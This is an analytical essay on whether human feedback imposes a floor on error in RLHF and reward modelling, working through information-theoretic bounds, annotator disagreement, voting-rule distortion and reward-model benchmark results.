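Noise still matters when feedback is limited, but that effect is not a floor. Real slips often don't average to zero, which is a better argument for counting noise. When an answer deserves the full 5 points, a slip can only lower the rating, so the average falls below 5 however many people rate it. But the formula in his theory already counts such slips as distortion.

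Noise can even remove part of a floor. Suppose raters must give whole numbers and an answer's correct score is 3.4. If every rater's impression is exactly 3.4, they all round down to 3, and the 0.4 is lost. If their impressions are spread evenly between 2.9 and 3.9, 60% of them give a 3 and 40% give a 4, and the average is 3.4. Engineers add noise to signals before rounding for the same reason, a technique called dithering.

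### A bias that varies but does no harm

Theorem 7 in Rodriguez Dominguez concerns RLHF. It treats the reward that people's feedback conveys as the true utility of an output plus a bias, and concludes that if the bias varies between outputs, training selects a policy that falls short of the best one. (A policy is the model's way of choosing outputs.)

Suppose three answers have true utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and people exaggerate by adding half of each answer's utility to its score. The biases are then 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the scores are 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The bias varies, but the third answer still has the highest score, so the policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer is still the best. The same is true for any bias that leaves the best answer with the highest score.

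RLHF usually penalizes moving away from the reference model, and with this penalty a proportional bias does change the policy. Multiplying all rewards by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight, β, by 1.5. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and β is 1, training on the true utilities produces an average utility of 2.58. Training on the exaggerated scores produces 2.75, because the policy gives the best answer more often. A developer could get the same result from the true utilities with a smaller β.

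Rodriguez Dominguez's argument is stronger for a bias that doesn't follow true utility, such as a liking for warmth. If people add 1.5 points to the second answer because it is friendly, its score rises to 3.5, above the best answer's 3. Without the penalty, training then selects the friendly answer and loses 1 point of utility. The theorem must assume that the bias changes which output ranks first, because variation alone doesn't guarantee that.

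### One judgement or the whole record

Cao's lower bound doesn't include the number of labels because he defines the learner as choosing an action after seeing the context and one human signal. If that signal is a single click, the bound is correct but doesn't apply to a learner that has trained on 100,000 clicks about the same target. If the signal is the whole record of feedback, the bound is still correct, but it must use the capacity of the whole record. Cao counts capacity this way in his upper bound, where m judgements can carry up to m times the capacity of one.

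In statistics, the usual practice is to count the whole record. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe the standard procedure. If n samples are independent once the true hypothesis V is known, then

I(V;S₁,…,Sₙ) ≤ I(V;S₁) + … + I(V;Sₙ).

Substituting this sum into Fano's inequality gives a minimum number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. It doesn't show that any error persists at every sample size.

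In the earlier calculation with 1,024 candidate rules, one of which is right for every case, Fano's lower bound on error fell to zero after about 48 judgements at 0.19 bits each. A standard calculation shows that 167 judgements are enough to identify the right rule with 99% probability if annotators are right 75% of the time and any two rules give opposite answers on a random half of the questions.

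A limit per judgement is the right model when each case has its own unknown target. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want full ones, and nothing in their messages reveals which. Each user clicks once to indicate a preference, and the click is wrong 25% of the time. The chatbot will misjudge at least 25% of its users, even with data from a million others. Cao's definitions fit this situation well, because he draws a new target for each case and gives the learner a human signal about it.

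He could reply, and be partly right, that much of alignment is like this, because people want different things and new situations raise new questions. But the learner can draw on other people's feedback whenever targets have something in common, for instance if users who write long messages tend to want full answers. A reward model also has to score new answers that no human has clicked on, which only makes sense if the earlier clicks contain information that applies to those answers.

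Cao's bound could also apply to a whole dataset if all the feedback passed through one shared judgement. Suppose every annotator follows the same written guideline, and the guideline contains only 2 bits of information about which of the 1,024 rules is right. Clicks based on it cannot contain more than 2 bits about the rule, by the data-processing inequality, so the learner errs at least 70% of the time however many people click. This is probably the best case for Cao's conclusion, but his model excludes it because it assumes that judgements are independent from one sample to the next.

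### When two truths produce the same feedback

One theorem in Rodriguez Dominguez, Theorem 5, survives these objections. He frames it in terms of causal inference, and it implies that if two versions of the target would produce the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. The copy-or-reverse example doesn't contradict the theorem, because its two rules produce different patterns of labels.

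A result in *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the size of the resulting floor. Suppose two possible targets give different answers on a fraction D of cases but produce identically distributed feedback. Then, for any learner and any number of labels, the expected error is at least D/2 under at least one of the targets.

The proof starts from the fact that a predictor can agree with only one target on any case where the two differ, so its error rates under the two targets add up to at least D. The feedback has the same distribution under both targets, so the learner cannot tell which one is true. The larger of its two expected error rates must therefore be at least D/2. A learner that ignores the data and picks one of the targets by coin toss has an expected error rate of exactly D/2 under either target.

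Anahtarci uses content moderation to illustrate the problem. The instruction "label the comment toxic or safe" doesn't mention sarcasm. On one reading, a sarcastic "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic, and on another, only literal insults are. If labellers would give the same labels whichever reading the designer intended, more labels don't reveal which one it was. The labels can still be accurate on average, because the two readings agree on most comments. If 4% of comments are sarcastic in this way, no learner can guarantee an error below 2%.

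The same theorem has a more general form that also covers random mistakes:

worst-case error ≥ (D/2) × (1 − TV).

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the feedback would look under the two targets. It is 0 if the feedback would be identical and 1 if it would always identify the true target. In the copy-or-reverse example, the rules disagree on every case, so D is 1. One label gives a TV of 0.5 and a bound of 25%. With 25 labels, TV is above 0.99 and the bound is 0.3%, which is exactly the learner's error. TV stays at 0 if the feedback is the same under both targets, but with any difference it approaches 1 as labels accumulate.

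The number of bits in a judgement is a poor guide to whether there is a floor on error. A judge who is right 60% of the time on every case supplies only 0.03 bits per judgement, but sets no floor. A judge who is always right on 95% of cases and always answers yes on the other 5% supplies about 0.95 bits per judgement, if yes and no are equally likely to be right. But if two possible rules differ on exactly those 5%, no learner can guarantee an error below 2.5%.

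This floor is weaker than the one in Theorem 1 because it limits only what a learner can guarantee across both possible targets. A learner that happens to favour the right target may make no mistakes, but the feedback cannot show that the target is right.

If more than two answers are possible, the floor is higher. Anahtarci shows that when the targets can be any combination of the possible answers, the lowest achievable worst-case error is the average of 1 − 1/k across cases, where k is the number of possible answers to each case. If 10% of cases have three possible answers and the rest have one, that error is 6.7%.

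Anahtarci also tested for this kind of ambiguity in a small language model, Qwen 2.5-3B, acting as a judge. The test counts the cases where the model gives at least two labels a probability above a set threshold. One prompt chosen in advance produced a positive lower bound on the floor, while a paraphrase of it and prompts that stated an exact rule produced a bound of zero. A zero bound doesn't prove that a prompt is unambiguous, but the difference suggests that this ambiguity can depend on wording, which developers can change. The result applies only to this model and these prompts, and Anahtarci doesn't claim that people would find the same instructions ambiguous.

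### What the experiments measured

Rodriguez Dominguez supports his theory with four sets of experiments, each comparing a score based on human feedback with a hybrid that adds an auxiliary signal. For the first, he trained three small language models on real preference data and measured how often they picked the preferred answer in a pair. He varied the number of training examples from 2,000 to 16,000. The table gives accuracy with human feedback only, then with the hybrid.

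| Training examples | BERT-tiny | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.3% / 41.1% | 35.5% / 39.5% | 34.9% / 38.4% |
| 4,000 | 41.0% / 40.9% | 40.6% / 40.9% | 39.7% / 40.9% |
| 8,000 | 42.9% / 42.7% | 44.6% / 43.0% | 44.4% / 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 43.7% / 46.1% | 44.1% / 44.7% | 45.7% / 46.5% |

All these accuracies are below the 50% that random guessing would achieve on pairs. Either the models learned something opposed to the preferences in the test, in which case reversing their choices would improve their accuracy, or the measure has a chance level below 50%. A further test supports the second explanation. When he flipped 40% of the human labels at random, DistilRoBERTa's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 39.4%. If the chance level were 50%, the noise should have raised the accuracy towards it. The figures are hard to interpret until it is clear which explanation is right.

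Even taken at face value, the results don't show a floor. Human-only accuracy rose by between 6 and 11 percentage points as the data grew eightfold, and two of the three models were still improving at the largest size. At 8,000 examples, the hybrid was less accurate than human-only training for all three models, although Rodriguez Dominguez writes that it "matches or exceeds human-only performance across scales". The hybrid's advantage shrank from between 3.5 and 4 points at the smallest size to between 0.6 and 2.4 at the largest. This looks more like an extra signal that helps most when data are scarce than a gap that more data cannot close.

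The second set uses an artificial task with a known reward, so error against the true target can be measured. As the weight on the human signal rose from 0 to 1, the score's error relative to the true reward increased from 0.33 to 5.20. Accuracy on pairs fell only slightly, from 51.0% to 49.3%. The learner was close to guessing even when the human signal had no weight, which left little room for human feedback to lower its accuracy. The growing error may partly reflect the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten increases its distance from the true reward without changing any choice.

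In the third, a language model called Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. The auxiliary signal was 1 if a solution's final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't, and the hybrid score was

α × human score + (1 − α) × auxiliary signal.

Accuracy was 69.6% with the human score alone (α = 1), 86.8% at α = 0.75, 98.3% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 0.25 and below. But the auxiliary signal is the same answer key that defines accuracy, so accuracy at α = 0 had to be 100%, and the results at intermediate values of α depend only on the human score. The hybrid picks the wrong solution when the human score favours it by more than (1 − α)/α. Ignoring ties, the human score therefore preferred the wrong solution in 30.4% of pairs, by more than a third of a point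 in 13.2%, by more than 1 point in 1.7% and never by more than 3.

The 69.6% shows that this score often rewarded wrong solutions. But it was measured at only one amount of human feedback, so it doesn't show whether the error would persist with more feedback.

The last experiment uses HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The auxiliary signal was whether a program passed the tests, and the "human" score came from a reward model trained on style. That score picked the working program 48.1% of the time (± 1.9 points), no better than chance. The tests alone again scored 100%, because a working program was defined as one that passed them. The result fairly illustrates a signal that carries no information about the target, but a reward model for style is a poor stand-in for people judging whether code works.

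The hybrid also scored 48.1%, even though the test results had half the weight. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to rescaling both signals before mixing them, which he says removed the differences in test results within each pair. But rescaling a pass and a fail within a pair would turn them into +1 and −1, which preserves the difference. A more likely explanation is that the human scores also became +1 and −1, so that with equal weights, every disagreement between the two signals would end in an exact tie. If the evaluation counted ties as errors, the hybrid's accuracy would then equal the human score's. In that case, giving the tests slightly more than half the weight would have raised it to 100%.

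## Whether there is a right answer apart from what people judge

Error is measured against a target, so the case for an error floor depends on the target chosen. Changing the target can create or remove a floor even if the feedback stays the same. In the lease example, the right answer could be the one that matches the lease, the one the annotator would choose after full deliberation, the one with the greatest average benefit to everyone affected, or the one people choose. Rodriguez Dominguez lets Y* be any standard that feedback doesn't fully reveal, so it could be any of these except the last.

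### Facts and considered judgements

If annotators miss the winter clause in the lease, they are wrong about the document, however many of them agree. Checkable facts like this give the clearest case for a floor on error. Developers can also avoid the floor most easily in these cases, because anyone who can check the fact can supply the missing information directly.

Annotators often have no document to check, as when they judge whether advice is tactful. Xing's target is the judgement that the developer wants the annotator to reach after processing all the relevant information. With this target, the floor measures the gap between hurried and careful judgement. But the target also depends on a criterion that the developer chooses. If the developer wanted completeness, an annotator who reads every clause and still prefers the friendlier answer counts as mistaken, even though he made no mistake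 by his own standard.

Deliberation may also fail to lead to a single conclusion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of research in which people construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. If someone's conclusion still depended on the wording after long reflection, there would be no fixed answer against which to measure the error in their feedback.

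Researchers sometimes settle the question by convention. In a test on Wikipedia comments, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) uses a reference panel's judgement as a stand-in for the truth about which comments are personal attacks. This makes error measurable, but any mistake the panel members share counts as correct.

### Disagreement without error

Now suppose the target is what people choose. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a learner that has to predict the next person's choice does best by always predicting A, and it is wrong 40% of the time. More votes will not lower this error rate. Its excess risk is still zero, because no available predictor does better.

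The 40% is irreducible uncertainty, the error that remains for every predictor with the same inputs, so it doesn't count towards an error floor. Rodriguez Dominguez's main theorem doesn't apply here because the task is to match people's feedback, so the best fit to that feedback is also the best possible answer.

This holds only if the annotators represent the people whose choices matter. If annotators choose A 60% of the time and users would choose it 30% of the time, more data from the same annotators will not correct the mismatch. Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the learner's inputs. If everyone who prefers A writes long messages and everyone who prefers B writes short ones, a learner that sees the messages can predict every choice.

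### When a sincere majority lowers average benefit

A vote shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 point from answer A, compared with answer B, and 40% lose 3. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins, but it changes average benefit by

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

No voter has made a mistake. If the minority lost only 1 point each, A would raise average benefit by 0.2, and the votes would be exactly the same. A learner that sees only the votes can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't guarantee an average loss below 0.15, which it achieves by choosing A a quarter of the time. (These figures are illustrative and come from no published source.)

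Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this problem as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which spares most students a little reading but may deprive poorer students of the chance to afford college.

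They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model implicitly applies a voting rule called the Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and every pair compared equally often, the model ranks answers by the average share of votes each wins against the others. The table adds a third answer, C, which everyone likes slightly less than B.

| Answer | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit | Average share of votes won |
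|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | −0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first, although most people prefer A. B is also the best answer on average here, but only by luck. If A made the minority worse off by 1 point instead of 3, the votes and the ranking would stay the same and B would be the wrong choice. The model follows neither majority rule nor average benefit, and its ranking of A and B depends on whether C is in the data. It also gives people a reason to vote insincerely, since the 60% could move their favourite, A, into first place by claiming to prefer C to B.

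The Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another because it uses only each person's ranking of the answers. An answer that would ruin someone counts the same as one she merely likes least. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every answer, as random slips might. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because income affects the value of one answer far more than the others. The researchers also prove that no deterministic method can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. But they don't insist that average benefit is the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

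### How much average benefit can be lost

People with strong preferences tend to choose more consistently, so how consistently people vote is some evidence of how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person in the first example chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Those who gain 1 from A choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 3 choose it 5% of the time. A then gets only 46% of the votes and correctly loses.

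But the curve flattens for large differences. Someone who loses 6 from A chooses it 0.2% of the time, hardly different from 5%. If 80% of people gain 1 from A and the other 20% lose 6, A lowers the average benefit by 0.4 but still wins 59% of the votes.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this flattening can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β, unrelated to the training penalty of the same name, is the same for everyone and measures how consistently choices follow utility. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

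(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited people. The bound is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. It rises with β because more consistent voters reveal less about the strength of their preferences. At β = 5, a method can guarantee only 39% of the best achievable average.

The proof describes a population whose votes give no information about which answer is best. In an example with β = 5, 39% of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while 61% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.3. Every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly, whichever answer is the special one. The special answer is worth 0.39 on average and the others 0.18, but a learner can only guess which is special. With many answers it will almost always guess wrong, which leaves an error floor of about 0.21. Lowering the 0.3 towards zero and rebalancing the groups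 raises the ratio of the two averages up to 2.5, but the absolute loss becomes tiny, so a high distortion doesn't always mean that people lose much.

Some of the loss in current practice comes from the training method rather than the votes. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses no reward model and searches for a random mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that it matches the bound exactly. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the minimum for large β, and it can grow exponentially in β when there is a limit on how far the model may move from its reference model. This happens because no single set of scores fits a divided population, so the reward model is less accurate on rarely compared pairs, and the limit may force a choice between those answers.

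These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to serve. The bound for all methods also depends on each person giving only one comparison. If each person judged the same pairs many times, a learner could work out everyone's utilities and choose the best answer. The learner would still need everyone to have the same β, because otherwise a person who is merely more decisive would look like one who cares more.

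### What lies behind a split vote

Which target makes sense depends partly on whether a vote is split because people made mistakes or because they want different things. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish the two. The table gives three explanations of an even split.

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with himself on a repeat | People who would decline to choose |
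|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice is random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks the answers are tied | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again separates lasting differences between people from ties and randomness, and letting people decline to choose separates ties from randomness. In the model, the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier choice is half the variance between people's average votes, with A scored as 1 and B as −1. The tests used only artificial data, and the method assumes that people judge afresh the second time instead of remembering their first choice.

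Recent datasets with repeated judgements suggest that the answer depends on the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared them again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If people have a stable preference and slip at random, 68% agreement implies that each judgement is wrong about 20% of the time. People disagreed with themselves in the other 32% of comparisons. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, two people disagree at most half the time on average, so lasting differences between people could add at most 18 percentage points to that 32%. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement about these responses did not come from lasting differences.

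People who rated how similar two responses were gave much steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But agreement between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.61 for similarity of form, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random slips can't explain most of the disagreement between them, and they may have had different but stable ideas of what "similar" means.

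The wording of instructions also affects agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Its own study with ten annotators found a similar change of 0.07.

Asking annotators why they disagreed gives another kind of evidence. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements about chatbot answers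 to vague prompts, taste in style, views on when a chatbot should refuse, and errors that some annotators missed.

The way annotators read can give some sign of whether they were careless. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses they compared. Annotators who agreed with others were more likely to have reread the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, which suggests indecision more than haste.

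None of these studies gives a general split between carelessness, unclear instructions and taste, and tasks differ so much that a single figure would mean little.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

Those who treat disagreement as noise have a good case when the task has a definite answer. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), developers can retrain annotators who ignore instructions, rewrite ambiguous instructions, and repair or discard items that contain too little information to judge.

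Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, build this view into the reward model. All annotators share one true reward r, but differ in reliability s, which depends on known facts x about them, such as education:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(x) × (r_A − r_B)).

An annotator with s near zero has little influence, and one with a negative s tends to choose the worse answer. The method needs facts about each annotator, and researchers must fix part of the reliability formula in advance because the data can't otherwise separate reliability from reward. It also requires that all annotators share the same reward. If a minority prefers short answers and the majority prefers long ones, the model can treat the minority as reliably wrong.

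Others argue that removing disagreement destroys information about the people or the text. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes this case for tasks where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence can have several legitimate readings, and the position paper argues that a model should represent them all. On this view, forcing annotators to agree produces a precise answer even where no single answer is right.

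Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects real differences in values, but want developers to check first that people hold stable preferences at all. In two datasets, inconsistent annotators shifted the results as well as adding random variation. Leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. This is strong evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but weaker evidence that the filtered verdicts are better, because filtering may also remove people with different views.

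Consistency is a limited test. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would give the same judgments if asked again, and a model might then personalise its answers when the developer only needed to define the word. Annotators who share a blind spot would also pass the test, because they would make the same mistake each time.

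A compromise is to decide task by task whether there is a right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses or unclear guidelines, and as information when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method to help assess whether a given task more plausibly has one shared truth or a separate truth for each person. Deciding by task is probably the most defensible position, since the same chatbot answer may contain both a factual error, such as a wrong notice period, and a tone that some people like.

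### Modelling distributions and groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score for each answer with a distribution of scores, which widens where hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being given that information.

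They then tested reward models on pairs of one safe and one harmful response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. One version of the new method, which ranked answers by a very pessimistic estimate of their score, did so in 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method needs no extra labels, but to infer the spread of scores from the same votes, it has to assume a form for their distribution. Developers can use it to detect that an average hides a conflict, but it can't reliably recover average benefit.

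Information about who wants what makes a larger difference. In the first example, a chatbot that could distinguish the two groups would give A to the 60% and B to everyone else. This would raise the average benefit by 0.6 compared with giving everyone B, without requiring information about how strongly anyone felt. It works only when people can receive different answers. A moderation rule for a shared forum has to be the same for everyone, so how strongly people feel still matters there.

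Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend NLHF to groups that may overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. With one comparison per person, their method eventually matches Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. Distortion approaches 1, the ideal, in a group whose members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give. The developer must name the groups in advance and know each person's membership during training and use. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case bound does not improve.

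They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person from the ratings. With the method, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary NLHF, which learns one policy for everyone, left that group worse off than random choice did.

Developers could also ask people how much they gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such numbers by least squares recovers average benefit, even with hidden context. In the first example, reports of 1 from the 60% and −3 from the 40% would average −0.6, so the learner would reject A. But this works only if one person's 3 means the same as another's, and anyone who wants more influence has a reason to exaggerate.

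## What limits reward models in practice

Researchers can use reward models to test these arguments on real data, because developers measure how often the models' scores match people's choices. But a model that matches annotators' choices 73% of the time may be as accurate as they are, or it may have learned their mistakes. Experiments that change only the labels, only the language model or only the amount of data give a better idea of where the errors come from.

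### What a score of 73% means

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that its reward models predicted their choices about 72% of the time. Anthropic reported in the same year that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is usually above the rate at which labellers agree with one another, so the limit on OpenAI's data is probably higher than 73%.

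Suppose each annotator picks the better answer with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)², so a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If two annotators agree 73% of the time, each one's accuracy, a, is (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 84%. A perfect reward model would therefore match one annotator's labels about 84% of the time. A model that matches them 73% of the time is as accurate as another annotator.

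The same reasoning recovers a model's true accuracy from its measured score. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

true accuracy = (measured score + a − 1) / (2a − 1).

OpenAI's 72% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 82%, and a score of 80% would correspond to 94%. (OpenAI did not make this calculation.)

The figure of 84% assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. At the other extreme, annotators might always be right on 46% of pairs and guess at random on the rest. They would again agree 73% of the time, but each would be right only 73% of the time, so a perfect model would score 73%. With an agreement rate of 73%, a perfect model would therefore score between 73% and 84%.

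Errors that annotators share cause a worse problem. Suppose each pair of answers has a favourite, which each annotator independently chooses 84% of the time, but in one pair out of ten the favourite is the worse answer. Two annotators still agree 73% of the time, the same rate as if the favourite were always the better answer.

| Reward model | True accuracy | Score against one annotator | Accuracy by the formula |
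|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 77% | 90% |
| Always picks the annotators' favourite | 90% | 84% | 100% |

A developer who chose between these models by their scores would choose the worse one. The formula measures agreement with the annotators' usual choice, which is correct only if the annotators share no errors.

### Recent datasets and tests

Annotators now appear to agree much more than they did in 2022, but part of the improvement comes from how developers process the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists in science, programming or a particular language. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale. Agreement was 0.890 on a measure that counts large disagreements more than small ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

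Before calculating the 0.890, the NVIDIA researchers kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even these differed by more than two points. This kind of filtering can produce agreement even among random ratings. If five people toss coins, at least three of them always get the same result. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but the 0.890 still can't be used to estimate how accurate one annotator is. The filter also discards pairs on which, as the researchers acknowledge, some annotators may have missed something important, and a learner needs correct labels most on those pairs.

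Tests with independently checked answers avoid much of this difficulty. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random choice would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for the highest-scoring model at the time, which averaged 84.1%.

| Task | How the researchers checked the answers | Score |
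|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the topic | Changed the prompt to produce off-topic answers | 98.4% |
| Safety | Rubrics and manual checks | 96.7% |
| Factual accuracy | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Several equally good answers | Manual checks | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then manual checks | 77.6% |
| Following precise instructions | A program, then manual checks | 66.3% |

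The last task includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". No one can dispute whether an answer obeys this, so unclear standards or a noisy answer key can't explain the errors. Mistakes in the training labels still may, because annotators seldom check every letter.

These scores look lower than they would on pairs. A model that picks the correct answer out of four 84.6% of the time would prefer that answer to a random one of the three wrong ones between 84.6% and 94.9% of the time. The figure is 84.6% if all three wrong answers outscore the correct one whenever the model errs, and 94.9% if only one does.

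The winning model had only 8 billion parameters and beat several with 70 billion. It belongs to the series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The developers assembled 40 million preference pairs using both human verification and language models that judged answers with human preferences as a guide, so the model's score does not reflect human feedback alone.

### Changing the labels or the model

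Researchers can separate errors in the labels from errors in the model by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models on two collections of preference data. In mathematics, the starting model mattered most. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on two 70-billion-parameter models, and the choice of preference data made no consistent difference. Errors in mathematics therefore depended on what the language model had already learned. In other areas, the data mattered more. One collection helped most with safety and staying on topic, and the other with factual accuracy. For every starting model, combining the two collections gave a better average than using either alone.

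Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different datasets. They tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must choose between a correct and an incorrect answer written in various styles.

| Training data | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% |
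| HelpSteer3, all of it | 78.5% |
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code comparisons in English | 79.9% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual comparisons only | 82.4% |

Training on the multilingual part alone gave the highest score on this test, although that part contains only about 8,000 comparisons, a fifth of the total. Adding labels from the other groups made the model worse. Random error does not easily explain this, since more independent labels should have helped.

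One possible reason is that the researchers had asked programmers comparing code to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked, while the tests counted only whether it worked. A reward model trained on those comparisons alone scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, another test with correct and incorrect answers, where chance is 50%. One trained on the smaller set of science comparisons scored 66.7%. The programmers may have made few mistakes by the standard they were given, but their labels were poor evidence of whether the code worked.

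### Whether accuracy levels off

Votes on public forums let researchers study far more comparisons than developers could afford to buy. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired replies to the same post and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On the first version of RewardBench, the model trained on Quora scored 69.0%, the one trained on Reddit 77.0%, and the one trained on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 84.4%. Scores differed by as much as 15 percentage points with the same number of labels, so the number of labels alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model will perform.

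They then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. On answers with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or fluent text that missed the question, test loss kept falling as a power law in the amount of data. On questions with definite answers, such as mathematics and coding, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while small ones showed limited or no improvement. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend.

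The first two results count against a general floor at this scale. Even with millions of labels, a small model's lack of progress could be mistaken for a limit of the feedback if nobody trained a larger one. The third result looks more like a floor, but Wang and colleagues suggest that their models became less influenced by style as training continued, while some of the subjective tests favoured longer or richer answers. A model could then become more accurate about content without improving its score.

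A more controlled experiment replaces people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used one with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. They measured how much gold reward a policy gained when it optimised the smaller model's score. The gain grew roughly as

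√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use up in moving away from its starting point.

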